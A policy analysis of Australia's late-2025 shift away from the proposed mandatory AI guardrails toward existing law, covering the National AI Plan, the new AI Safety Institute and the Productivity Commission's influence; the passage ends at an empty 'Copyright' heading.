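# The Productivity Commission's influence on Australia's National AI Plan and AI Safety Institute

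## What did the Australian government decide about AI in late 2025?

In late 2025 Australia's federal Labor government decided to keep governing artificial intelligence (AI) mostly through general laws, such as those on consumer protection, privacy, discrimination and online safety. On 25 November it announced an AI Safety Institute (the Institute), a public service body that tests AI models and advises ministers and regulators but cannot penalise anyone. On 2 December it published a National AI Plan (the Plan), which did not include a standalone AI act. Fifteen months earlier the same government had proposed ten binding duties for those who develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings.

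After the proposal and before the Plan, the government received advice from the Productivity Commission (the Commission), its independent advisory body on economic, social and environmental policy. The Commission holds public inquiries, publishes a draft report for comment and then gives the government a final report. It cannot make or block policy, and governments may ignore its advice. Its chair is Danielle Wood, an economist who previously ran the Grattan Institute, a public policy think tank. In August 2025 the Commission urged the government to pause the ten duties and rely on existing law, and the Plan broadly took that approach.

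### The mandatory guardrails proposal

The government's name for the ten duties was "mandatory guardrails". Ed Husic, then the industry and science minister, launched them for public consultation in September 2024, as Abbott (2024), in *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, reported. The full proposal is in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), where officials called the existing regulatory system "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. Many existing laws, they argued, bind the businesses that use AI and not the companies that build it, and they mostly deal with harm after it has happened. The guardrails were meant to work earlier. An organisation developing or deploying high-risk AI would have to:

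1. set up and publish a process that makes clear who answers for compliance;
2. run a risk management process;
3. secure the system and check the quality and origin of its data;
4. test the system before release and monitor it afterwards;
5. keep humans able to oversee it and step in;
6. tell people when AI makes decisions about them, talks to them or generates what they see;
7. give affected people a way to challenge the outcome;
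8. share information with other firms in the supply chain;
9. keep records that outsiders can check;
10. assess and certify its own compliance, or have someone else do it, before the system goes on the market.

The proposal's scope depended on what counted as "high-risk". For AI with a known or foreseeable use, the department proposed principles instead of a fixed list. An organisation would consider the risks to people's rights, health and safety, and legal position, as well as to groups and the wider economy, society, environment and rule of law. It would also weigh how severe and widespread each effect might be. Software that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would count as high-risk because it can shut people out of work and discriminate between groups, while software that fills in payroll forms from existing timesheets probably would not. The department noted that this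 risk-based approach was consistent with findings the Commission had published in 2023.

A test based on use doesn't work well for general-purpose models, such as those that underlie chatbots, because nobody can list all their uses in advance. The department proposed to apply the guardrails to every such model, but it was clearly less certain here. Elsewhere in the same paper, it described the category as covering only advanced, highly capable models, and it asked the public whether a threshold of computing power, such as 10^25 or 10^26 operations, would be a better dividing line. Two of the duties were aimed at developers. They would have to test their general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities by attacking them as an adversary might, and anyone training a large state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous capabilities would have to disclose the training run to the government.

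Technology-neutral law addresses a harm whatever tool causes it. A ban on fraud, for example, covers both forged letters and cloned voices. AI-specific regulation applies because someone is using or developing AI, whether in one sector or across the economy. The guardrails were AI-specific under all three legal options for enacting them. The options differed in which laws would contain the new duties and who would enforce them.

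The first option was to amend existing laws sector by sector. Businesses and regulators would keep the regimes they knew, but the department expected this approach to worsen the gaps and inconsistencies between those regimes. Duties before release could apply only in sectors whose laws already allowed them, as with medicines and medical devices. Under the second option, Parliament would pass a framework law with a single set of definitions and guardrails. These would take effect only when other laws referred to them, so existing regulators' powers would still limit how far they could be enforced. The third option was a standalone AI act, most similar in design to a bill then before Canada's Parliament. It would bind developers directly, and an independent AI regulator, either a new body or an existing one with a wider remit, would enforce it wherever other laws fell short. The department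 saw a risk that this option would duplicate obligations, and setting up the regulator would take time and money.

Officials did not choose one of the options, though their comparison was most favourable to the third. Consultation closed on 4 October 2024. In *Taking responsibility*, Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024) counted 275 published submissions by mid-October. The government had not legislated by the May 2025 federal election. Labor won, and Tim Ayres replaced Husic as the minister responsible.

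### What the Plan put in their place

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources consulted selected industry, union and civil society groups before it published the *National AI Plan* (2025), which is mostly about growth. The first of the Plan's three goals is to capture the opportunity, through data centres, research and foreign investment. The second is to spread the benefits, through adoption by small businesses, training for workers and better public services. Regulation comes under the third goal, keeping Australians safe, which takes up about nine of the 37 pages.

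The National AI Plan commits the government to ensuring that "established laws remain the foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks". Agencies and regulators remain responsible for dealing with AI harms in their own fields. For instance, the medicines regulator still oversees AI in medical software, and the eSafety Commissioner still enforces online safety codes. Regulators report any gaps they find in the law to the AI Safety Institute.

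The Plan's safety chapter does not adopt the ten binding guardrails proposed in 2024 or even use the word "guardrails", but the government did not formally withdraw them. Alongside that proposal, the government had issued a Voluntary AI Safety Standard, partly so that businesses could practise for the binding rules. In October 2025, before the Plan appeared, the National AI Centre, the government's body for helping industry adopt AI, published new voluntary guidance with six recommended practices. MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* judged that this effectively replaced the earlier standard. One journalist, in the newsletter article *Meet the philosopher tasked with keeping Australians safe from AI*, wrote that the government had "ditched" the guardrails, a dedicated AI act and an independent regulator.

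That is a fair account of the result in December 2025, but the government decided against a single set of AI duties for the whole economy, not against ever regulating AI as such. It undertook in the Plan to introduce targeted laws where it found a need, and said that it "will not hesitate to intervene" if existing rules proved too weak. Some of the measures it listed were specific to AI. It was considering further restrictions on "nudify" apps, which use AI to fake naked images of real people, and reforms to tackle algorithmic bias. It also ruled out an exception to copyright law that would have let developers mine text and data for training. Australian law already included some AI-specific duties, and the Plan described it as "largely", not entirely, technology-neutral. Since March 2024, for example, an enforceable code under the Online Safety Act has required search engines to keep child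 sexual abuse material out of the results of their AI features.

### What relying on existing law means in practice

Suppose a retailer's chatbot tells a customer that she has no rights over a faulty fridge because she bought it 30 days ago. This is false, because a shop cannot set an expiry date for the guarantees in the Australian Consumer Law. The same law forbids misleading or deceptive conduct in trade, and the retailer is responsible for the false statement whether it came from a shop assistant, a printed sign or a chatbot. The customer can pursue the retailer for a remedy, and the national consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, can take it to court. Neither has to show that the retailer meant to deceive anyone, and no new statute about chatbots is necessary.

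The Treasury came to the same view after reviewing how consumer law applies to AI. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the review found that Australians have the same strong protections for AI products and services as for traditional ones. It identified only minor points to clarify, which the federal government would raise with the states and territories.

In this example, the law mostly applies after the customer has heard the false statement. The ban on misleading conduct does not require the retailer to test the chatbot before switching it on, or the developer of the underlying model to tell the retailer how it is likely to fail. The guardrails would have added such duties. Answering questions about fridges is hardly a high-risk use, but the proposal to include all general-purpose models would have covered the underlying model. Harm can also be difficult to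 prove. This is a small problem when a chatbot leaves a transcript, but a much larger one for, say, a job applicant who doesn't know that a screening system has marked them down. In 2024, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed this among the weaknesses of existing law, noting that people may struggle to establish that an AI system harmed them even when they have legal rights.

### The AI Safety Institute

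The Institute has a longer history than the Plan. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, traced it to a commitment that Australia made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, four months before Husic released the guardrails proposal. He was speaking at the press conference that launched the Institute, recorded in *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute* (Ayres, 2025). Ayres said that the Institute would operate from his department, test and monitor AI models, and advise the government on gaps in regulation and in its own capabilities. Charlton said it would look for new threats and then work with departments to reduce them.

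In the Plan, the government divided this work between upstream risks, which lie in what a model can do and how its developers built and trained it, and downstream harms, which happen to people when someone uses the system. The Institute studies both, but for downstream harms it mainly passes information to the regulators, who decide what to do with it.

Ministers initially described a stronger enforcement role for the Institute than it was given. Ayres and Charlton (2025), in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, promised that it would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". The Plan, released a week later, said instead that the Institute would support existing regulators in ensuring compliance. Internal briefs in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), released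 under freedom-of-information law, show that officials told ministers in February 2026 that the Institute "is not a compliance or enforcement body" and has no statutory powers. The Australian Government (2026), replying to a Senate inquiry in April, stated that the Institute "will not be a regulator". The enforcement body that the government later proposed, an AI safety regulator reported in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* in November 2026, was a separate institution.

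Setting up the Institute took longer than Ayres had suggested. He expected it to be running "early in 2026", while his department was planning to have its own testing of the most advanced models in place by 30 April. The February brief described a branch of the department with four teams, which would track emerging risks, run technical tests on advanced models, advise agencies and handle relations with regulators. The first head, Kate Conroy, arrived only in May, according to ABC News (2026), and the department was still describing her team as "working to establish" the Institute. Conroy, a philosopher by training, kept her post leading work on responsible AI at the Royal Australian Air Force, according to Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government’s AI Safety Institute* (2026).

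By the middle of the year, Australia's AI Safety Institute had started work. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*, described two early projects. One, with the research organisation Gradient Institute, concerns the unpredictable effects that can arise when AI agents interact unsupervised. The other, with the national science agency CSIRO, is on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with their users' values and goals. The AI Safety Institute also reports memorandums of understanding with leading AI developers. Through an international network of similar institutes, Australia has taken part in joint tests of how models perform in different languages and whether AI agents leak data or assist fraud.

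The government set aside a small budget for the AI Safety Institute: A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, or about A$7.5 million a year, and then A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, doubted this was enough. By her figures, Singapore's institute receives about A$11 million a year, and the United Kingdom allocated around A$460 million to its own in the 2025 spending review.

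## What did the Productivity Commission advise, and how good was its case?

The Commission advised the government to find out what existing law covers before writing any AI-specific law, and to treat such a law as a last resort. This was sound advice for uses of AI that a capable regulator already oversees, such as medical software, but weaker for general-purpose models. The Commission also warned that heavy regulation would reduce AI's benefits to Australia, but it never estimated what the mandatory guardrails would cost.

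### The inquiry

In December 2024 the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, asked the Commission for five reports on raising productivity, which had grown more slowly in the decade to 2020 than in any other for 60 years. Commissioners Stephen King and Julie Abramson ran the inquiry into data and digital technology, one of the five, which covered AI, copyright, data sharing, privacy and company reporting. On AI they concentrated on regulation, partly because businesses wanted to know what rules were coming and partly because a parallel inquiry was looking at workforce skills.

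The Productivity Commission published its interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), on 5 August 2025. Rountree, Lu and colleagues (2025) described it as "a very different vision" of regulation, with less intervention, in *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint*, a note for the law firm Allens. In *Cautious approach to AI regulation welcome, but business support is key* (2025), the accounting body CPA Australia welcomed the caution but wanted more help for businesses adopting AI. In *PC Report proposes to sell out Australian workers and their industries* (2025), the Australian Council of Trade Unions, the national union body, accused the Commission of uncritically accepting the arguments of multinational technology companies.

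More than 700 submissions followed. On the guardrails, the Commission cited ten participants, mostly business groups and large companies, who wanted to delay binding rules until the reviews of existing law were complete. It cited 14 who disagreed, including unions, child safety organisations and digital rights groups. Three more, including the Law Council of Australia, supported the reviews but had reservations about a pause. The final version of the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) is dated 10 December, eight days after the Plan, and was published on 19 December.

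### From three recommendations to two

King and Abramson made three draft recommendations on AI in August. Draft recommendation 1.1 was to finish, publish and act on the current reviews of existing law, and to start any that were missing. Draft recommendation 1.2 was to use AI-specific regulation only as a last resort. Draft recommendation 1.3 was to pause the guardrails until the reviews were complete, then apply them only to harms that neither existing law nor new technology-neutral law could deal with.

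The Productivity Commission kept recommendation 1.1 almost unchanged in its final report but dropped its call for a pause, because the government had by then published a Plan without the guardrails. Instead, recommendation 1.2 named the guardrails, alongside the European Union's AI Act, as economy-wide regulation that would have to pass the last-resort test. The Commission also made that test slightly easier to pass. In August, it accepted AI-specific regulation only where technology-neutral law was not feasible. In December, it also accepted AI-specific regulation where technology-neutral law was feasible but could not reduce the risk enough.

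### How the test works

The Commission calls each review a gap analysis. The agency that already regulates a field carries it out, consulting industry, consumers and the AI Safety Institute. It takes one use of AI at a time and works through five steps:

1. **Added risk.** The agency looks at how people use AI, or soon will, and whether this makes serious harm more likely than it would be without AI. It also works out who is in a position to reduce the risk.
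2. **Existing law.** It checks whether current law covers the added risk, perhaps with clearer guidance or better enforcement.
3. **Amended law.** If current law falls short, it considers whether an amendment would close the gap.
4. **Technology-neutral law.** If no amendment would do, it considers a new law against the harm itself. The benefits should outweigh the costs, and the law should differ as little as possible from those of major economies.
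5. **The last-resort test.** Only if all of this fails should the government consider AI-specific regulation, and only for that use.

The preference for technology-neutral law has a good reason behind it. A ban on discrimination in hiring applies to both a prejudiced manager and badly designed software. A ban that covered only software would still let the manager discriminate, and would discourage employers from buying software even when the software was no worse than the manager. New laws can be technology-neutral too. After AI made sexual deepfakes easy to produce, Parliament made it a crime in 2024 to share sexual images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or fake.

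The Commission cited a review by the medicines regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), as a model for gap analyses. A program that looks for tumours in scans, for example, adds the risk that it will miss some. The law already covers the program as a medical device, and the TGA found its legislation "largely appropriate" for AI. Some terms, such as "manufacturer", may need amending because it is not always clear whom they cover when the product is software. With those amendments, the analysis can stop at the third step. The TGA also compared its rules with the ten guardrails and found close parallels for all of them, so a company selling the program would have had to prove much the same things twice.

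This was about the most favourable example the Commission could have chosen. Medical devices are among the few products that Australian law already requires to be checked before sale, whereas no equivalent of the TGA checks the software an employer buys to screen job applicants. The TGA review also dealt with only one main statute, and many of its findings were that something needed further review.

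The procedure also leaves open what happens when people disagree about whether existing law is enough. Unions wanted employers to consult workers before bringing in AI. The Productivity Commission replied that section 205 of the Fair Work Act already requires workplace agreements to provide for consultation on major changes likely to have a significant effect on employees. Industry awards, which set minimum conditions, have similar clauses. The ACTU and the United Workers Union argued that section 205 is inadequate for AI, but employer groups disagreed. The Commission recorded the dispute in its final report without taking a side.

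### The objections to the guardrails

The Commission liked the ten practices as a voluntary guide, particularly for small firms without formal risk management procedures, but objected to making them compulsory.

One objection, that the proposal ignored existing law, was too strong. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had explained why it found existing laws insufficient, and two of its three legal options would have worked through those laws. But it had not shown, field by field, where the guardrails would duplicate existing duties, and the TGA's comparison suggests that the overlap could be large.

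Parliament could have limited duplication without waiting for every review by passing a framework law. *Submission to the Productivity Commission* (Davis, Sacher and Santow, 2025), written for the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, proposed such a law, with default definitions and duties that other laws could replace. Parliament could then let the medical device rules replace the guardrails, while the defaults applied in fields without such rules.

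The Commission also objected to treating every general-purpose model above a technical threshold as high-risk. The department had not set the threshold, so the duties might have applied to common products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Businesses could fairly complain about the missing threshold, but its absence doesn't show that covering those products would be a mistake.

Gradient Institute's *Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook* (2025) argued that reviewing AI use by use suits older systems, such as those for credit scoring, but not advanced general-purpose models. The capabilities of these advanced models change unpredictably, people use them for tasks nobody foresaw, and even their developers understand little about how they work inside. A gap analysis also cannot cover uses that appear after it is finished. The paper called for a national scientific body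 to study and measure the technology first, rather than broad binding rules straight away.

The Commission did not reply directly to this argument in its final report. It welcomed the newly announced AI Safety Institute and expected the Institute's monitoring and testing to help agencies with their gap analyses. This partly answers the argument, because agencies might learn of new dangers sooner, but the Institute has no power to make developers act on its findings.

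The Commission's final report added the objection that the guardrails regulate processes, such as testing and record-keeping, instead of outcomes. A company could follow every step and still cause harm. The ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S) replied that outcome-based laws need help to work on AI, because AI systems and their supply chains are so complex and opaque that applying any existing law to them is "extremely difficult". A rejected job applicant, for instance, might need the employer's records of how the software ranked people to prove discrimination. Davis and colleagues went further, suggesting that whoever is responsible for a decision made with AI should be presumed liable for its effects unless they can show otherwise.

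The Productivity Commission answered that a single set of duties was too rigid. It said the guardrails would add nothing in some high-risk uses, because it is already clear who is liable, and would not be enough in others. It wanted gap analyses to establish which laws need the extra support. This is a reasonable argument against imposing all ten duties everywhere, but it implies that some existing laws may be unenforceable against AI without such duties.

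### Waiting for the reviews

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Davis and colleagues supported gap analyses but called a review of the entire body of law "Herculean" and unnecessary. They proposed a quick review of the most serious risks while officials continued to develop the guardrails. The Commission rejected doing both at once, arguing that nobody could design the guardrails to fit with other laws before knowing where those laws fell short.

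The Commission's case for pausing the guardrails until the reviews were complete would be more persuasive with a deadline. The Commission wanted the reviews done "urgently" but gave no date, and it did not say who would decide that they were complete. It expected them to cover most areas of civil and criminal law. By December 2025 it could name three completed reviews, by the health department, the TGA and the Treasury. The guardrails could therefore have stayed on hold for years without any minister deciding against them. Sheard, Suzor and colleagues added in *Submission to Productivity Commission Pillar 3* that the interim report disregarded many recent findings by regulators, departments and law reform bodies, including gaps those bodies had already identified.

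Both sides claimed that their approach would give businesses more certainty. The Australian Information Industry Association told the Commission that unfinished lawmaking had created a "wait-and-see" effect and was dampening investment. MYOB, an accounting software company, wanted to know the timetable for the guardrails, the definition of high-risk and who in the supply chain would be liable. These complaints were about not knowing the rules, so a clear law could have answered many of them. The Commission replied that new and untested laws create their own uncertainty until courts interpret them. It preferred that the government commit explicitly to using AI-specific regulation only as a last resort. Such a commitment would reassure firms for as long as they expected the government to keep it.

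### The productivity estimates

The Commission's economic argument starts with multifactor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Published estimates of AI's contribution over a decade range from 0.5% to 13%. The Commission considered gains above 2.3% likely. It reached that figure by revising the lowest estimate, which came from the economist Daron Acemoglu. He had multiplied the share of the economy that AI will affect by the average gain within that share.

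| Step | Acemoglu | Productivity Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI is profitable | 23% | 70% |
| Share of economic activity affected | 4.6% | 14% |
| Productivity gain in that activity | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Gain across the economy over ten years | 0.53% | 2.3% |

The largest change is in the second row. Acemoglu's 23% came from a study of image-recognition systems at 2022 computing prices. The Commission assumed that half of adoption would involve custom systems and half ready-made products. Custom systems would be profitable for 50% of tasks as computing became cheaper, and ready-made products for 90%. The Commission also assumed that AI would often save capital as well as labour. If a programmer gets more done, for example, her employer also gets more out of her laptop and office.

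The Commission used an approximation from Acemoglu to convert a 2.3% gain in multifactor productivity into a 4.3% gain in labour productivity. On Australia's 2023–24 output of A$2.67 trillion, the labour productivity gain comes to A$116 billion. This figure is best read as the extra output in a single year once the whole gain has arrived, not as a total for the decade.

Several critics thought this too optimistic. The *Submission to the Productivity Commission's Five pillars of productivity inquiry* (2025), from the think tank Per Capita, argued that the benefits were neither clear nor guaranteed. Davis and colleagues cited a study in which 95% of organisations adopting generative AI saw no return, and another of 25,000 Danish workers in which chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours. These results show that early adoption was often disappointing, but they are weak evidence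 about a whole decade. The Commission noted that most of its evidence came from earlier, weaker models, so its estimate may well be too low.

The bigger problem is that the A$116 billion measures the benefits of AI, not the cost of regulating it. In an appendix, the Commission acknowledged it had "not been able to directly estimate" the effects of AI reforms. Under its formula, rules that prevented one in ten of the expected uses would cost nearly A$12 billion a year by the end of the decade, and rules that prevented one in a hundred would cost a tenth of that. The Commission gave no basis for choosing between such figures.

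The Commission cited the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, as evidence that regulation can be costly. Researchers have found that, relative to the United States, European firms cut data storage by 26% and investment in technology ventures fell by 24%. Another study found that the number of new apps entering the global market halved. Davis and colleagues went too far in saying there was little, if any, evidence that such laws stifle innovation. But the Commission noted that most of the research covers only the short term and that firms may since have adapted. The comparison with the guardrails is also loose, because the privacy law covers personal data across the economy, while the guardrails were mostly limited to high-risk uses.

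The Commission did not estimate the cost of AI's harms either. Davis and colleagues did so roughly for scams. Australians lost more than A$2 billion to scams in 2024, and losses rose by over 25% in early 2025, which suggested an extra cost of around A$500 million a year. That estimate is probably too high, because it attributes the whole increase to AI. Still, without a figure for what the guardrails would cost or how much harm they would prevent, the Commission could not show that the guardrails would do more harm than good.

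### What other countries had done

The Commission thought Australia should generally follow international rules instead of inventing its own, because the country imports much of its AI. In August the Commission described AI-specific regulation as "relatively rare" and listed four main examples. By December it had examined all 38 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, and concluded more cautiously that there was no consensus.

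It measured this by economic output. Places with broad AI laws produced 35% of the OECD's output, those with narrow laws 16%, and those that had passed no AI law 49%. By the Productivity Commission's own list, though, 23 of the 38 OECD countries had broad AI laws. These were South Korea and 22 members of the EU, which share one act. The United States, which had no federal AI law, accounts for much of the difference between the two measures. The Commission was right that major economies disagreed, but a country looking for rules to follow could have found them in most OECD countries.

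### Severe risks

The Commission argued that few of AI's risks are wholly new and that AI mostly makes existing harms easier to cause and larger in scale, so regulators should deal with the added risk. Good Ancestors, an Australian policy organisation, had warned the inquiry that AI could make terrorist attacks easier and was developing faster than regulators could manage. It also opposed delaying AI-specific law. Its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) had already called for an AI safety institute, both to reduce the risks of the most advanced models and to speed up the adoption of safe ones.

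The Commission acknowledged such dangers, repeating a list from the *International AI Safety Report* that includes biological and chemical attacks and loss of control over AI. But when it explained how to fill gaps in the law, its examples were deepfakes, unclear definitions, fraud, privacy, environmental damage and disputes over liability. It did not work through a case in which a model helps someone to kill many people.

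Existing law would cover the harm in such a case, because mass murder is already a crime. But that would not make the law adequate, since criminal law does not by itself oblige a developer to test a model for this danger before releasing it. The Commission accepted this kind of reasoning for cars. In Australia, a new car model must meet detailed technical standards before anyone can import it, so regulators do not have to wait for crashes to reveal dangerous designs. By the Commission's own test, the most capable AI models were plausible candidates for similar treatment, but the Commission did not examine whether they qualified.

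## How far did the Commission's advice shape those decisions?

The Commission's advice probably made it easier for the government to drop the guardrails, but there is little direct evidence that it was decisive. The best evidence of influence comes from August 2025, when the Treasurer took up the idea of a gap analysis two weeks after declining to commit to it. But the government did not credit the Commission in the Plan, and some of the policies that matched its advice predated it. Ministers also rejected the Commission's most contentious idea, a copyright exception for AI developers. The AI Safety Institute did not originate from the Commission's advice.

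### What happened in August 2025

The Commission's final report is dated eight days after the Plan, too late to have influenced it. The Commission quoted the Plan in that report and welcomed the Plan's reliance on existing law. Any influence must have come through the interim report of 5 August, the meetings that followed it or private advice.

The interim report was well timed because it came out before the Economic Reform Roundtable, a meeting of ministers, business leaders, unions and experts that Chalmers had arranged for 19 to 21 August. A Startup Daily article (2025) by someone who co-wrote the report described it as the third of five due before the meeting. InDaily's *Clamps on AI could mire Australia in productivity mud* (2025) expected AI to be a key topic there.

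In *Press conference, Canberra*, held on 6 August, Chalmers (2025) called the Commission's work "one of the key inputs" into the government's thinking. When a reporter asked whether he would commit to the gap analysis that the Commission wanted, he declined, saying he was "not in the business of ticking and flicking specific recommendations". He also said that the Commission's broad directions were "largely consistent" with views on AI that he had published the previous weekend, so by his own account he already leaned the same way. He may have known roughly what the Commission was about to publish, but he did not say so.

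Wood had access to the key ministers. Chalmers was hosting investors with about A$3 trillion that day, partly to discuss AI infrastructure. He expected Wood to attend, along with Ayres and Charlton, who later signed the Plan's foreword. What she told them about regulation is not public.

The roundtable discussed AI on its second day. Wood was arguing publicly at the time that AI could raise the average worker's income by A$4,300 a year over a decade. That is roughly the Commission's A$116 billion divided by Australia's population, so it is better read as extra output per person than as a pay rise. Sally McManus, secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), accepted that AI had potential but doubted that workers would benefit automatically. In Treasury's *Opening remarks, Economic Reform Roundtable day 3, Parliament House, Canberra* (2025), Chalmers said the discussion had brought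 the group "a bit closer" to consensus on parts of the issue.

When the roundtable ended on 21 August, Chalmers named AI as one of ten areas for reform and said that Ayres would speed up his work on a national AI plan (Chalmers 2025, *Press conference, Canberra*). The government still had to choose between a single AI Act and existing regulation, and would do a "gap analysis" to see whether existing laws were enough.

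This change of position within 15 days is the closest thing to direct evidence that the Commission's advice had an effect. But the Commission was one of several dozen participants at the roundtable, and Chalmers still regarded a single AI act as possible.

The government published the Plan just over three months later, but it contains no general gap analysis. It reports the Treasury's findings on consumer law and mentions reviews of health care and medical devices, but it doesn't assess whether existing laws could do what the guardrails were meant to do. In its final report, the Commission was still asking for the missing reviews to begin "immediately". The government therefore reached the conclusion the Commission favoured without finishing, at least in public, the process that was supposed to justify it. This suggests that ministers did not simply follow the Commission's advice.

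### Comparing the advice with the Plan

| Commission's advice, August 2025 | The Plan, December 2025 | Government's earlier position |
|---|---|---|
| Start with existing law | Existing law is "the foundation" | Existing regulation was "not fit for purpose" (2024) |
| Pause the guardrails until the reviews are complete | No guardrails, and no date or condition for returning to them | Proposed in September 2024, then undecided |
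| Finish the reviews of existing law and start any that are missing | Lists several reviews and asks regulators to report gaps | Money for reviews in the 2024–25 Budget |
| Use AI-specific regulation only as a last resort | Targeted laws "where needed", with no last-resort test | No such test |
| Consider a copyright exception for AI training | Exception ruled out | No work under way on changing copyright law |

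The first two rows are the best evidence of the Commission's influence. Rountree and colleagues pointed out in August 2025 that the Commission's recommendation was aligned with one of the models in the government's guardrails paper. The resemblance is limited, because all three of the department's legal options would have enacted the ten duties, while the Commission wanted to find out first whether any of them were necessary. The Plan has no binding guardrails, which makes it closer to the Commission's advice than to anything the department proposed in 2024.

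The third row is much weaker evidence of the Commission's influence. In May 2024, seven months before Chalmers commissioned the inquiry, the 2024–25 Budget set aside just under A$40 million over five years for work on responsible AI, including clarifying and strengthening existing laws. The Productivity Commission acknowledged that this money funded several of the reviews. The health department published its review in July 2025, a month before the interim report. So the Commission was largely urging the government to finish what it had started. The Plan did promise one further analysis, of whether workplace relations law can deal with AI's risks, but unions also wanted that for their own reasons.

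The Commission did not get what it asked for on the last-resort test. In December, after the Plan was published, it was still suggesting that the government explicitly commit to the test.

The Plan doesn't mention the Commission in its text or its ten references. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources cited the Tech Council of Australia, an industry lobby group, for a claim about detecting lung cancer, and a report by the AI company Anthropic for Australia's use of its chatbot. It did not use the Commission's A$116 billion estimate. The omission is only weak evidence against influence, because most of the references support statistics and the Commission had published only a draft by then.

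### Where the Institute came from

The Commission did not propose a safety institute in its AI recommendations in August or December. In the final report, it discussed Australia's AI Safety Institute only as a body the government had just set up.

The commitment that Charlton traced to the Seoul summit is a better explanation, since Australia made it seven months before the Commission's inquiry began. The announcement came 18 months after that commitment. Requests from groups such as Good Ancestors may have helped sustain the commitment in the meantime, but Charlton cited Seoul rather than those groups.

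The Commission could still have influenced the Institute's duties. Collecting regulators' reports of gaps in the law fits the Commission's approach well, but it would have been an obvious job for the Institute even if the Commission had never written about AI.

### Who credited the Commission

In public, ministers explained the Plan by its aims. Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians* (2025) quoted Ayres restating the Plan's three goals. In an April 2026 response, the Australian Government restated its reliance on existing law, again without naming the Commission. Officials had consulted 21 agencies on the response. The Commission was not one of them, though an advisory body that runs no programmes would not normally be on such a list.

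The ministers' silence is also evidence that they did not use the Commission mainly as political cover. Independent advice is most useful as cover when a government announces an unpopular reversal, but the government did not use it that way when it announced one in the Plan. Perhaps the advice had become awkward to cite, since unions had attacked the interim report and its ideas on copyright had alarmed artists.

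According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, officials wrote on the guardrails consultation page that feedback on that proposal helped to form the Plan. The consultation had closed ten weeks before Chalmers commissioned the inquiry, so this feedback reached the government without the Commission's help. The Commission later used some of the same feedback in its final report, citing guardrails submissions from IBM, Telstra, Mastercard and others to support the point that large companies already follow similar practices. Where the Plan and the Commission agree, the same businesses may have influenced both.

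Press accounts mentioned the Commission's advice alongside the government's decision without showing that the advice caused it. IAPP listed the advice with consultation feedback and similar changes overseas, and relied on an ABC News report for what the Commission had recommended. The news report *Australia to 'Accelerate' Broad Adoption of AI Under New National Plan* went further by saying the government had "agreed to pause" the guardrails, although the Plan contains no such agreement. That wording suggests the government was accepting a recommendation, and the report then mentioned the Commission's call for a pause.

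Several specialists discussed the change without mentioning the Commission. In Scimex's *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'* (2025), a collection of expert comments, Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School welcomed an approach "premised on a regulatory gap-analysis". She connected it with innovation and productivity growth, which are the Commission's themes, but attributed that emphasis to the government.

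### Other explanations

The guardrails had lost momentum before the Commission commented on them. By August 2025 Husic had left the portfolio and, as Rountree and colleagues noted, the government had still not indicated its direction. A new minister with no stake in his predecessor's proposal might well have let it lapse anyway. But on 21 August Chalmers was treating a single AI act as still possible, so the government had not yet decided to drop the proposal.

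Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit*, attributed the reversal to money. They argued that avoiding big legal changes makes sense if the Plan's main goal is to attract international data centres, and that governments around the world had moved from caution to an AI race. They did not mention the Commission. They relied on the Plan itself, which supports their argument fairly well. The department wrote that companies had announced Australian data centre investments that could exceed A$100 billion, and that the Plan should give global investors "confidence and certainty". But it did not say that the guardrails would have driven those investors away, so the link to the reversal is an inference.

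Foreign governments were also reconsidering AI regulation. IAPP described a European Union proposal to delay parts of its AI Act, efforts by the Trump administration to stop American states from regulating AI, and a call by South Korea's president to roll back some rules. Timothy Koskie of the University of Sydney, another of the experts in the Scimex collection, saw "strong political headwinds" against regulation from the United States, with which Australia had also agreed to negotiate a technology deal. But Goldenfein and colleagues noted that the EU already bans the riskiest systems, and that South Korea, Japan, Brazil and China all have rules for risks specific to AI. A modest Australian law would therefore not have been unusual.

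Business groups and unions also lobbied the government. Chalmers said on 6 August that he was consulting 75 chief executives and senior business leaders in a fortnight and that the roundtable had drawn around 900 submissions. The Tech Council was due at that day's investor meeting. Business groups generally wanted the guardrails delayed, and they got this. Unions did not get the binding rules they had wanted, but the Plan promised workers and unions "a strong voice" in how workplaces adopt AI. According to IAPP, the ACTU welcomed the Plan, four months after it had denounced the Commission's interim report. The Commission had taken no side on whether the law on consulting workers was adequate, so its advice had little influence on this part of the Plan.

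All of these pressures would have pushed the government away from the guardrails even if the Commission had published nothing. The Commission's own contribution is hard to isolate because the pressures also reached the government partly through the Commission, which repeated business complaints about uncertainty and treated the lack of international agreement as a reason for caution. Its most distinctive contribution was probably to turn a loose set of interests into a respectable argument for waiting, while the Treasurer was publicly looking for a middle path.

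### Copyright

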